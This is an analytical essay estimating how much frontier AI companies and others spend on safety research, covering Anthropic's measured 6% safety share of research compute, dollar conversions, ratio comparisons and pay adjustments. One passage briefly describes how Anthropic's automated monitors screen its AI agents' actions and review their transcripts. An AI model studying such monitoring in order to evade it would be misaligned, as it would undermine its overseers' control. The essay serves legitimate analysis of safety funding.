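Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed three things for companies to track: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its compute goes. Anthropic directly measured the third over one week, 13–20 July 2026, and found that about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety work.

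When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. If another 4% of research compute fell into this category, splitting it evenly would raise the safety share by a third, from 6% to 8%. Anthropic hasn't said how large the category is, so the 8% is only an example, but its rule at least removes one easy way to inflate the safety figure.

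It is less clear how Anthropic treats the monitoring of its own AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes the safety work as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it as "safety monitoring". The two descriptions could imply quite different totals. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and an automated monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks. This screening uses compute and probably prevents some harm, but it is an operating cost, like a security guard's wages. A strict count of research would include it only where the purpose was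 to develop or test the monitor.

#### What the 12% means

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, which news reports explain in incompatible ways. Soni writes that the safety share rose to 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also give 12% as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary's account, in which the share is 6–12% depending on the type of research, is consistent with this. But more than a month later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work.

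The first reading has much better support, and it can be checked. If AI-driven research is part of the total, and 12% of its compute goes to safety when the average for all research is 6%, it can't account for more than half of research compute. At exactly half, it would account for the whole 6%, and the other half would include no safety research. At 20%, it would contribute 2.4 of the six percentage points, and the other 80% of research compute would have a safety share of 4.5%.

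The choice doesn't affect a company-wide estimate, because safety's share of all research compute is 6% on either reading. It would be wrong to add the two figures to get 18%, or to use 12% for the whole company because it is higher.

#### Turning 6% into dollars

A dollar estimate requires Anthropic's total compute cost and the fraction that went to research. We assume that compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with the $5.56 billion that Gan reports for the second quarter alone. It is also consistent with a Wall Street Journal report, quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025.

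For the research fraction, Gan uses the accounts to show that compute for paying customers was at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73% therefore went to everything else. The calculation is:

**$8.95 billion × 73% × 6% = about $0.39 billion**

This estimate illustrates the method and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. One problem is that Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, while Gan's 73% is the share of compute spending that doesn't go to paying customers, which also includes free users and the company's internal use. If these took 13% of compute spending, research would be 60% and the estimate would fall to $322 million. Their share may be smaller than that, because Gan's equivalent figure for 2025 is at least 62%, and a separate outside estimate put research at about 60% that year. But 73% is a minimum, so the true share outside paying customers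 could be higher.

The 6% comes from a single week just after the six months to which the calculation applies it. If a large capabilities training run was under way that week, the safety share would have been lower than usual. Gan also notes that the measurement relied on best-effort labels. A job labelled "evaluation" might test for dangerous behaviour or check whether the latest model has become better at coding.

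An hour on one chip can also cost far more than an hour on another, so safety's share of chip-hours can differ from its share of spending even if every job is labelled correctly. Suppose that Anthropic measured its 6% in chip-hours, and that its safety researchers use older chips at half the hourly cost. Of every 100 chip-hours, safety would use six, which would cost as much as three ordinary ones. Its share of the cost would therefore be 3/97, or 3.1%, just over half the original 6%.

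| Assumption changed | Safety compute, first half of 2026, $ million |
|---|---:|
| None | 392 |
| Research takes 60% of compute spending | 322 |
| Research takes 50% | 269 |
| Typical safety share is 4% | 261 |
| Typical safety share is 8% | 523 |
| Safety work uses chips at half the hourly cost | 202 |

Errors can also combine. A 4% safety share with research at half of compute spending gives $179 million, while an 8% share with research at 80% gives $573 million. A published estimate should therefore be "a few hundred million dollars", with the calculation shown, because giving $392 million in a summary would imply knowledge that nobody outside the company has.

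Even so, the central figure for six months is about three quarters of what philanthropic funders committed in all of 2025, including their training and policy grants. It is also twelve times McAleese's annual total for all four companies. A field total that leaves out company spending probably misses a large part of the field, even if the low estimates are right.

Doubling the half-year figure gives an annual estimate of $0.78 billion, assuming the second half of the year matches the first. Multiplying the second quarter's $5.56 billion in compute spending by four and applying the same percentages gives $0.97 billion, assuming every quarter matches the second. This estimate is higher because compute spending rose from the first quarter to the second. Gan calculates that compute spending rose fourfold in a year, so both estimates may be too low for the next twelve months.

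A constant share can look like a growing commitment when spending is reported in dollars. Anthropic didn't measure the share in 2025, but if it was also 6%, the same arithmetic gives $7.3 billion × 62% × 6% = $272 million for the full year. Annualised safety compute would then have nearly tripled to $784 million without the company giving safety any higher priority. The 6% is more informative about priorities than the dollar figure, provided that Anthropic keeps measuring it in the same way.

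#### Adding the people

The $0.39 billion covers compute only. According to Business Today, Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher who spends three months working out how an AI system might deceive its overseers may use almost no compute, and neither the 6% nor the $0.39 billion would reflect that work.

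If 300 of the 5,300 employees do safety research, at a fully loaded cost of $1 million each a year, half a year of their time costs $150 million and brings the total to $542 million. With 100 people the total is $442 million, and with 600 it is $692 million. The headcount and the cost per person are both guesses, but staff could easily add between a tenth and three quarters to the compute figure. McAleese's doubled salary figures couldn't be added in the same way, because they already allow for some compute.

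Comparing the two methods also shows that doubling salaries can leave too little for compute. At $0.78 billion a year, 300 safety researchers would each use about $2.6 million of compute. Doubling McAleese's $360,000 salary figure leaves only $360,000 per person for compute, offices, taxes and everything else. Compute alone would fit within that allowance only if Anthropic had about 2,200 safety researchers, more than 40% of its staff. A multiplier of two would be plausible for Anthropic only if the compute estimate were several times too high. The multiplier may still suit a policy team whose members mainly write.

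#### What better records would look like

Anthropic intends to publish its measurements regularly and plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them. Repeated measurements would address the problem of relying on a single week. Outside access could help check the labels, if evaluators can see the underlying jobs and not only the totals.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more thorough system. Each company would keep a database recording the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data for every workload. It would then weight the chip-hours by chip type, sort the workloads into capabilities and everything else, and publish each category's share of compute. The weighting would correct for differences in what a chip-hour costs.

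Dean and Larsen's purpose, however, is to verify that companies have slowed down, so their dividing line isn't quite the one a safety estimate needs. In one of their example disclosures, capabilities research takes 20% of compute and customers take 51%. The remaining 29% would include both safety research and other things, such as internal use, so a safety total would need a further split. It would also need more precision than their system may be able to provide. They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. In the illustration above, safety research is only about 4.4% of Anthropic's total compute spending. If their 6% means six percentage points of all compute, the error is larger than the whole amount to be measured, though still small enough to detect a large cut in capabilities research.

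For companies that publish no safety share, the best option is to give a range per dollar of compute spending. If half of a company's compute spending goes to research and safety takes 2–10% of that half, each $1 billion of compute spending includes $10–50 million of safety compute. A range is better than applying Anthropic's 6% to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because nobody has shown that companies with different products, staff and policies allocate the same share.

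### Counting publications

A company's published research is much easier to observe than its spending. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared what share of the research output of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind was about safety. The accompanying page, *safety blogs*, describes a sample of 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 DeepMind papers from an index that starts in 2023.

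The author collected each item's title and date, then used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to assign each title probabilities for safety, capabilities and other. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its safety share changed over time. The most surprising result was a clear decline in Anthropic's safety share. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that a fresh reader might now rank it level with OpenAI.

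The author also cautioned that the share of safety research may not have changed if Anthropic's capabilities teams simply started publishing more. This is a serious problem for estimating spending from publication counts, because companies have commercial reasons to keep most capabilities work secret. Suppose a company completes ten safety projects and 90 capabilities projects each year. In the first year it publishes eight of each, so safety makes up 50% of its publications. The next year it publishes eight safety projects and 16 capabilities projects, and the safety share drops to 33%, even though safety made up 10% of its projects in both years.

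The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year. If half were about safety, a 90% confidence interval for a single year would extend roughly 20 percentage points either way. For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, it would extend more than 30 points either way. Fitting a curve across years narrows these intervals by using data from neighbouring years, so a long trend can be clear even when no single year's figure is. But it doesn't correct for selective publication, which affects every year.

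Rounding also loses information, since a title with a 45% probability of being about safety counts as zero and one with 55% counts as a full safety publication. Counting also gives a short post the same weight as a paper that took twenty people a year and a lot of compute. For these reasons, multiplying a company's research budget by the safety share of its publications would give a very poor estimate, usually much too high. The raw number of safety publications is a better use of the same data because it doesn't depend on how much capabilities work the company hides. A large fall in that number would at least be a reason to ask whether the safety team had shrunk or become more secretive.

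### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Companies have also pledged compute for safety. These pledges don't show what was actually spent, though estimators with no better data may be tempted to count them as spending. In the best-known example, OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to give its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was set up to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

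The 20% pledge was a share of a fixed stock of compute, while the figure Anthropic measured in 2026, which is less than a third as large, is a share of the research compute it used in one week. The two are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute on the day it makes such a pledge. It owes its safety team 20 units, or five a year for four years. If it keeps buying chips and uses 40, 80, 160 and 320 units in those years, it can keep its promise in full while giving the safety team 12.5% of its compute in the first year, 1.6% in the fourth and 3.3% over the whole period.

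The wording also left the timing open. OpenAI could have provided the same amount each year or saved most of it for the end, so an outsider couldn't have known in 2024 whether it was behind schedule. An estimator would have needed the amount of compute secured by July 2023, its cost and a delivery schedule to convert the pledge into annual dollars.

Later reporting suggests that even a careful conversion of the compute pledge into dollars would have been far too high. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute and had repeatedly rejected the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into the four-year period.

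In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside safety researchers, connected with the same programme. These grants are easier to count than the pledge because each recipient can confirm how much money arrived and when. In a total for the field, they belong under company spending.

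## Choosing the capabilities figure to compare with

Published ratios of capabilities spending to safety spending range from about 100:1 to 10,000:1. Some of that spread comes from the safety totals, which differ several-fold even for the same year. Most of it comes from the capabilities figure, which can be anything from the cost of one training run to the construction budgets of the largest technology companies.

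### What each figure includes

The largest figure in common use is the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), reported that this spending was set to rise 77% in 2026, to $725 billion, which puts 2025 at about $410 billion.

Much of that money has little to do with capabilities research. It pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud servers as well as AI chips, and many of the chips are used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that roughly half of Meta's went to the systems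 that choose which posts and advertisements people see. The frontier teams also use part of their share to serve customers.

Capex also covers several years of computing at once. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Anthropic spent $7.3 billion. Their combined $23.3 billion is under 6% of the four companies' capex, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute by the end of the year. Adding their cloud spending to the capex would count many chips twice, since both rent from the companies that buy the chips.

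Venture investment is money raised, which a company may hold for years and then spend on sales, customers or safety. Totals for the same year can also differ widely. Tom Barnes, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, told the Future of Life Institute podcast that $250 went into making AI more capable for every $1 that went into making it safe. He counted philanthropy and private investment in 2023, including about $100 million for safety, which implies about $25 billion for capabilities. But *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) quotes a count of $20 billion raised by eight organisations in the first three months of 2023. At that rate, the year's total would be $80 billion and the ratio 800 to 1, though a single large deal can dominate a quarter.

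A frontier AI company's operating costs are closer to one year's activity, but they include customer service, sales and legal work. If a company's costs rise from $10 billion to $13 billion because it has more customers, and its safety spending stays at $100 million, the ratio of costs to safety spending rises from 100 to 130 with no increase in research.

Research compute is a much better match for the intended meaning of "capabilities spending", and it covers much more than the cost of training released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. The pattern was similar at two Chinese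 companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares. Final runs accounted for about 23% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12% of $216 million at Z.ai. Research compute also includes compute for safety research, which the estimator has to subtract to get capabilities spending.

Research payroll needs the same subtraction. It also understates capabilities spending because it leaves out compute, probably the largest cost of capabilities research.

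The ratios below are calculations from the figures above and the earlier safety totals, except for Barnes's 250, which is his own.

| Capabilities figure | $ billion | Safety figure | $ million | Ratio |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Capex, four companies, 2025 | 410 | Narrow grant count, 2024 | 100 | 4,100 |
| Capex, four companies, 2025 | 410 | Philanthropic commitments, 2025 | 513 | 800 |
| Private investment, 2023 (implied) | 25 | Barnes's safety figure, 2023 | 100 | 250 |
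| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | 5 | Narrow grant count, 2024 | 100 | 50 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills, 2025 | 23.3 | Philanthropic commitments, 2025 | 513 | 45 |
| Anthropic's research compute minus safety, first half of 2026 | 6.1 | Anthropic's safety compute, same period | 392 | 16 |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | 0.5 | Narrow grant count, 2024 | 100 | 5 |

Using Manifund's unadjusted $566 million for 2025 would lower the 800 to 1 ratio to about 720 to 1, a small change compared with the differences between rows. The 4,100 to 1 ratio is a mistake because it divides 2025 capex by 2024 grants. Epoch AI estimates that the big cloud companies' capex grew about 70% in 2025, which suggests roughly $240 billion for the four companies in 2024. Dividing that by the $100 million in 2024 grants gives 2,400 to 1, and dividing it by the $245 million that four large funders reported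 for 2024 gives about 980 to 1.

### The "10,000 to 1" ratio

*Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page, attributes a 10,000-to-1 ratio of capabilities to safety investment to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The ratio probably comes from dividing the two figures in the page's next line. Companies spend more than $100 billion on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in all areas, while public-sector safety research gets about $10 million.

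Russell's first use of the ratio has not been traced, so the attribution is second-hand. He made a related comparison at a Senate hearing in July 2023. According to FedScoop, he said that roughly $10 billion a month was going into AGI start-ups, about ten times the funding of the US National Science Foundation, and asked how to direct that flow towards safety. In a written statement that December, he used the $20 billion quarter and again compared it with the foundation's budget. Both comparisons are with public funding for science in general, and the written statement doesn't contain the 10,000 to 1 ratio.

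The ratio might have come from these figures. $10 billion a month is $120 billion a year, and $20 billion a quarter is $80 billion a year, so $100 billion would be a fair round number. The $10 million matches what the National Science Foundation planned to spend each year on its AI safety programme in 2023 and 2024. If this guess is right, the ratio compares private investment in AGI with one American public programme and leaves out philanthropy, other governments and the companies' own safety teams.

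The ratio of 10,000 to 1 is too high for the field as a whole. With $410 billion of capex, it would mean that safety spending in 2025 was only $41 million, but philanthropic commitments alone were more than twelve times that. The wiki page's own estimate of global spending on safety research is $250–400 million, which makes its ratio 250–400 to 1.

Russell has since used a much larger investment figure, $3 trillion, in Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* (February 2026). That can't be one year's spending. If the ratio were 10,000 to 1, safety would have received $300 million in total. Manifund's Trace database lists $3.5 billion of safety funding over the years it covers, which makes the ratio about 860 to 1. The two periods probably don't match, but the mismatch would have to distort the ratio more than tenfold for 10,000 to 1 to be correct.

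### A matched comparison

A fair comparison uses the same year, the same kind of performer and the same kind of cost on both sides. Comparing safety grants with technology companies' capital expenditure matches neither the performer nor the kind of cost. The ratio can still show how small philanthropy is beside the technology industry, but it doesn't measure the balance between safety and capabilities research.

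Estimates for Anthropic in the first half of 2026 allow a more like-for-like comparison of safety and capabilities spending. The earlier estimate put the compute it didn't use to serve paying customers at about $6.53 billion, and its safety compute at $392 million, using the 6% share that Anthropic measured. Subtracting safety leaves $6.14 billion for capabilities. The earlier staff example assumed 300 safety researchers at $1 million a year each. This comparison adds 2,000 capabilities researchers at the same cost per person. Both headcounts are guesses.

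| First half of 2026, $ million | Capabilities | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research compute | 6,142 | 392 | 16 |
| Research staff | 1,000 | 150 | 7 |
| Both | 7,142 | 542 | 13 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic spends about $13 on capabilities research for every $1 on safety research. Dividing its whole compute bill of $8.95 billion by the cost of its safety staff would give a ratio of 60 to 1 for the same six months.

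The compute ratio is more reliable than the dollar amounts behind it. If Anthropic's compute cost twice as much as assumed, both sides would double and the ratio would stay at 16 to 1. The ratio depends instead on the safety share. A typical share of 8% would make it 11.5 to 1, and 4% would make it 24 to 1. If safety researchers use chips at half the usual hourly cost, the ratio rises from 16 to 1 to about 31 to 1. A range between 10 to 1 and 30 to 1 is a reasonable summary for compute at this one company.

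The combined ratio assumes that safety and capabilities researchers cost the same, which matters much more when the safety researchers work at nonprofits.

### How much safety research is enough

Even when the safety and capabilities figures are perfectly matched, their ratio doesn't measure how much safety research the world needs. Capabilities research might be expensive because it requires huge training runs, while some important safety problems might need only a few dozen good people and little compute. If the necessary safety work costs $2 billion a year, raising capabilities spending from $20 billion to $200 billion doesn't change that cost unless the extra spending creates new safety problems. It may well create some, but the ratio doesn't measure how many.

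Changes in the ratio are just as hard to interpret. The four companies' planned capex for 2026 is about 390 times Manifund's expected grants, down from 720 times in 2025. Over the same period, annual capex would rise by $315 billion and grants by $1.3 billion. Someone worried about the pace of AI development might reasonably be more alarmed by the growing dollar gap than reassured by the falling ratio. The 2026 ratio also depends on which capex figure is used. Fortune (2026) cites analysts who expect AI capex in the US to exceed $600 billion in 2026, while Epoch AI expects the worldwide total to approach $1 trillion a year. With those figures, the ratio would be about 320 or 540 to 1.

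Some people argue for a minimum share anyway. In a 2017 discussion, *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?*, a commenter put funding for AI research at about 100 times funding for safety and thought it odd to spend only 1% of a project's effort on making sure it does what it should. The commenter quoted Russell's analogy that civil engineers don't treat "bridges that don't fall down" as a separate subject. The analogy is a good argument for making safety part of the design, but it is less help in setting a safety budget, because bridge builders don't record spending on safety separately from other construction spending.

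#### One third of research budgets

In the best-known proposal for a safety share, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. That allows at most $2 of other research for every $1 of safety. A third of Anthropic's $6.53 billion for the first half of 2026 would be about $2.2 billion of safety compute, or 5.6 times the estimated $392 million.

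"Ethical use" covers more than safety research, so more than $392 million of existing spending may count towards the one-third target. Counting product safeguards, for instance, would narrow the gap without any new research. The target is also based on a judgement about priorities rather than an estimate of what the extra money would achieve.

Gan does try to estimate that with the compute model mentioned earlier, starting with 50% of compute going to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. In one scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if nothing changes. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers it to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress. The same policy lowers a 25% chance to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger,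 which nobody has measured.

#### At least 1% of GDP

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, avoids capabilities spending altogether and asks what a society should pay to lower the risk of extinction. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His simplest formula multiplies three numbers:

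**s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

Here *s* is the share of GDP to spend. The effectiveness of 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The 180 is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000 per person.

The full model adds diminishing returns. At its baseline settings, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, no amount of money can remove more than half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different settings. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of runs gave an answer of at least 1%, 33% gave zero, and fewer than 2% fell in between. The answer is zero when the risk is small and money does little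 to reduce it. The column in DT Next says that at least 1% was justified in "almost every scenario", which fits the cases Jones discusses individually but not the simulations.

In the baseline result, the policy costs about four times what it gains. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, at $85,000 of GDP per head, while a fall in risk of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000, at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to mix its units. It measures spending against ten years of income but values a life at 180 single years of consumption, when the matching figure would be 18 ten-year periods.

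Using ten-year units throughout divides the benefit by ten. The table recalculates the best annual spending with that one change.

| Extinction risk over ten years | Draft's formula | Ten-year units throughout |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 1%, also valuing one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the other baseline settings unchanged, spending 1% of GDP a year would require a risk of about 2.6%. This weakens the claim that a 1% risk and pure self-interest are enough, but the case remains strong for anyone who thinks the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In January 2026, Gilson (2026) reported the same headline results, with the same average and one-third of runs at zero.

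Valuing other people's lives also raises the recommended spending. *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* adds to the model the small amount of altruism implied by foreign aid budgets, which roughly doubles the figure. Since it builds on Jones's framework, it may have the same problem with the units. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that society should pay a lot to reduce even a small risk of extinction. In that model, accepting the risk can be worthwhile only if extra wealth can improve people's lives without limit.

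The 1% figure is also easy to misuse as a target for research budgets. Jones's "mitigation" covers anything that lowers the risk, which could include enforcing treaties or giving up profitable uses of AI. He compares it with the pandemic, when the US lost about 4% of GDP, mostly because people stopped doing things. One per cent of US GDP is about $310 billion a year, roughly 600 times the philanthropic commitments of 2025, but those commitments fund work in many countries, and 1% of world GDP would be more than $1 trillion. Jones also suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. Raising $310 billion that way would take nearly a third of the $1 trillion that the world may soon spend each year on chips and data centres.

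So much money might not help. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) worried that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. The commenter's evidence was that many people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the risk. Jones's model doesn't allow for this possibility, because in it extra spending never raises the risk.

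## Correcting for differences in pay

The 13 to 1 ratio for Anthropic assumed that every researcher costs $1 million a year. Estimating how much research the money buys requires the actual pay of comparable researchers in each setting, with cash and equity recorded separately.

### Pay in each setting

Universities and government institutes often publish pay scales or put a salary range in their job adverts. They pay no equity, so the advertised salary is close to total pay. US nonprofits file a public tax return, Form 990, which gives total salaries, the number of employees and the pay of the best-paid staff. Dividing total salaries by the number of employees tends to understate average pay, because the form counts everyone who worked there at any point in the year. Suppose a nonprofit spends $2.8 million on salaries and employs 20 people during the year, but only 14 at a time on average.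 Dividing by 20 gives $140,000 per person, but the average annual salary is $200,000.

Company job adverts leave out most of the pay. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports that OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior job focused on AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. If the new head got only the average amount of stock, the advertised salary would be 27% of the total.

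Company accounts do include stock, but only as part of an average across all staff. Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost £258 million, or about £2.3 million each. Wages made up £87.4 million of this and shares £167.8 million. Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts that at about $1.06 million in salary and $2 million in shares per person. The average includes sales, marketing and government affairs staff, who probably earn less than the researchers.

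The subsidiary's revenue of £293 million would be a poor substitute for its staff costs. Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) explains that the American parent pays the subsidiary's costs plus a profit margin in return for research and other services. The revenue is therefore mostly the same staff costs plus a profit.

Anthropic's staff cost $1.711 billion from July to September 2026, of which about $1.1 billion was stock. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, expresses this as a monthly cost per employee, which is just under $108,000 with 5,300 employees. At that rate, each employee costs about $1.29 million a year, made up of $461,000 in cash, benefits and payroll taxes and $830,000 in stock. Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* points out that 5,300 is the headcount at the end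 of the quarter. If the company averaged 4,900 people over the quarter, the annual cost per person was $1.40 million.

The university, government and nonprofit figures in the table below are round-number assumptions, to be replaced with figures from real pay scales and tax filings. The two company rows cover all staff, not just safety researchers.

| Setting | Cash, $ | Equity, $ | Total, $ | Researchers per $10 million |
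|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PhD student | 45,000 | 0 | 45,000 | 222 |
| Postdoc | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 | 133 |
| Government institute | 130,000 | 0 | 130,000 | 77 |
| Professor | 180,000 | 0 | 180,000 | 56 |
| Nonprofit | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 50 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | 461,000 | 830,000 | 1.29 million | 7.7 |
| OpenAI UK, 2025 | 1.06 million | 2.05 million | 3.1 million | 3.2 |

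The last column is an upper limit for most rows, since benefits, overhead and compute would all reduce it. The figures are also based on everyone doing research full time. A professor who teaches for half the year supplies half an FTE of research, so $10 million in professors' salaries would buy about 28 researcher-years, not 56. Nor are the figures adjusted for experience, so the 222 PhD students count the same as 222 experienced researchers.

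The Anthropic row also suggests that the earlier assumption of $1 million per safety researcher was low. At $1.29 million each per year, 300 people would cost $194 million for the first half of 2026 instead of $150 million, and the company's estimated safety spending for that period would rise from $542 million to $586 million.

### What the accounts record and what employees receive

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Under US accounting rules, a company usually estimates an option's value on the day it grants the option, then records that value as a cost spread over the years in which the employee earns it. The recorded cost stays the same even if the share price later rises thirtyfold.

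The cost a company records for stock options can differ greatly from what employees gain from them. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91. On 19 November 2026 the company sold shares to the public at $83, and they closed that day at $97.17. Suppose an employee had 10,000 of these options, and Anthropic had valued them at $2 each (an invented figure) when it granted them. The company would have recorded a cost of $20,000, or $5,000 a year over four years. At the first day's close, the employee's gain before tax would have been $942,600. If the shares had fallen below $2.91, the options would have been worthless to the employee, but the company would still have recorded the $20,000 cost.

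The company-wide figures show the same gap. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* gives Anthropic's recorded stock costs as $1.2 billion for 2025 and $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the options employees could already exercise at the end of June 2026 were worth $50.1 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. That is about 15 times the stock costs recorded over the previous 18 months. The comparison is loose because some of the options must have been granted before 2025, but the stock costs from before then were probably much smaller.

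The $1.29 million per employee also excludes a large part of the staff's equity, because Anthropic's accounts had recorded no cost for restricted stock units (RSUs). These are promises to give employees shares once certain conditions are met. At Anthropic, the employee had to stay, usually for four years, and the company had to go public. The accounting rules put the cost at zero until going public counted as probable, and Anthropic planned to start recording it only in the quarter it went public.

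The correction nearly triples the annual cost per employee. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* reports a one-off charge of $8.2 billion on the day of the sale and another $24.1 billion over about two years. Spread evenly over 5,300 employees, the $24.1 billion comes to roughly $2.3 million per person a year. Adding that to the $1.29 million gives about $3.6 million. At that rate, $10 million buys fewer than three researchers instead of nearly eight, though their jobs are the same. The one-off charge is for work that employees had already done, so an estimator should spread it over earlier years. Adding it to the third quarter's costs and multiplying the total by four would wrongly give $7.5 million per employee.

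The amount employees receive for their shares depends heavily on when they sell. In 2025 Anthropic bought back shares at a $61.5 billion valuation, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026, current and former staff could sell at $25.91 a share. Someone who sold 10,000 shares at that price received about $259,000, but seven months later those shares were worth $971,700. Even after the public sale, many employees could sell only 10% of their holdings at first and another 35% after the annual results.

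The best figure for a spending estimate is the stock's value when the company granted it, spread over the years of work it paid for. This is closest to what the company offered in exchange for the research. Later gains came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly and didn't pay for any extra research.

### Dividing by pay

Economists who compare research spending across decades have a similar problem, because researchers' wages rise. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided US investment in research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result, which they called the effective number of researchers, grew 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s. Productivity growth didn't rise with it, and they concluded that each effective researcher was producing far fewer new ideas.

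As the OECD explains, dividing spending by pay doesn't give a headcount, because some of the money goes on equipment and materials. For AI safety, it is better to subtract compute and other non-pay costs before dividing.

The numerator and the denominator must also treat equity in the same way. A company with 100 safety researchers at Anthropic's average cost spends $129 million on them, of which $46 million is cash, benefits and payroll taxes:

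- $129 million / $1.29 million = 100 researchers
- $46 million / $461,000 = 100 researchers
- $129 million / $461,000 = 280 researchers
- $46 million / $1.29 million = 36 researchers

Either of the top two calculations works. The other two are easy mistakes to make if the spending comes from a company's accounts and the pay comes from a job advert.

Another mistake is to average the pay levels before dividing spending by pay. If a field spends $10 million at nonprofits and $10 million at Anthropic's rates, it employs about 58 people (50 + 7.7). The simple average of the two pay levels is $745,000, and dividing $20 million by that gives only 27 people.

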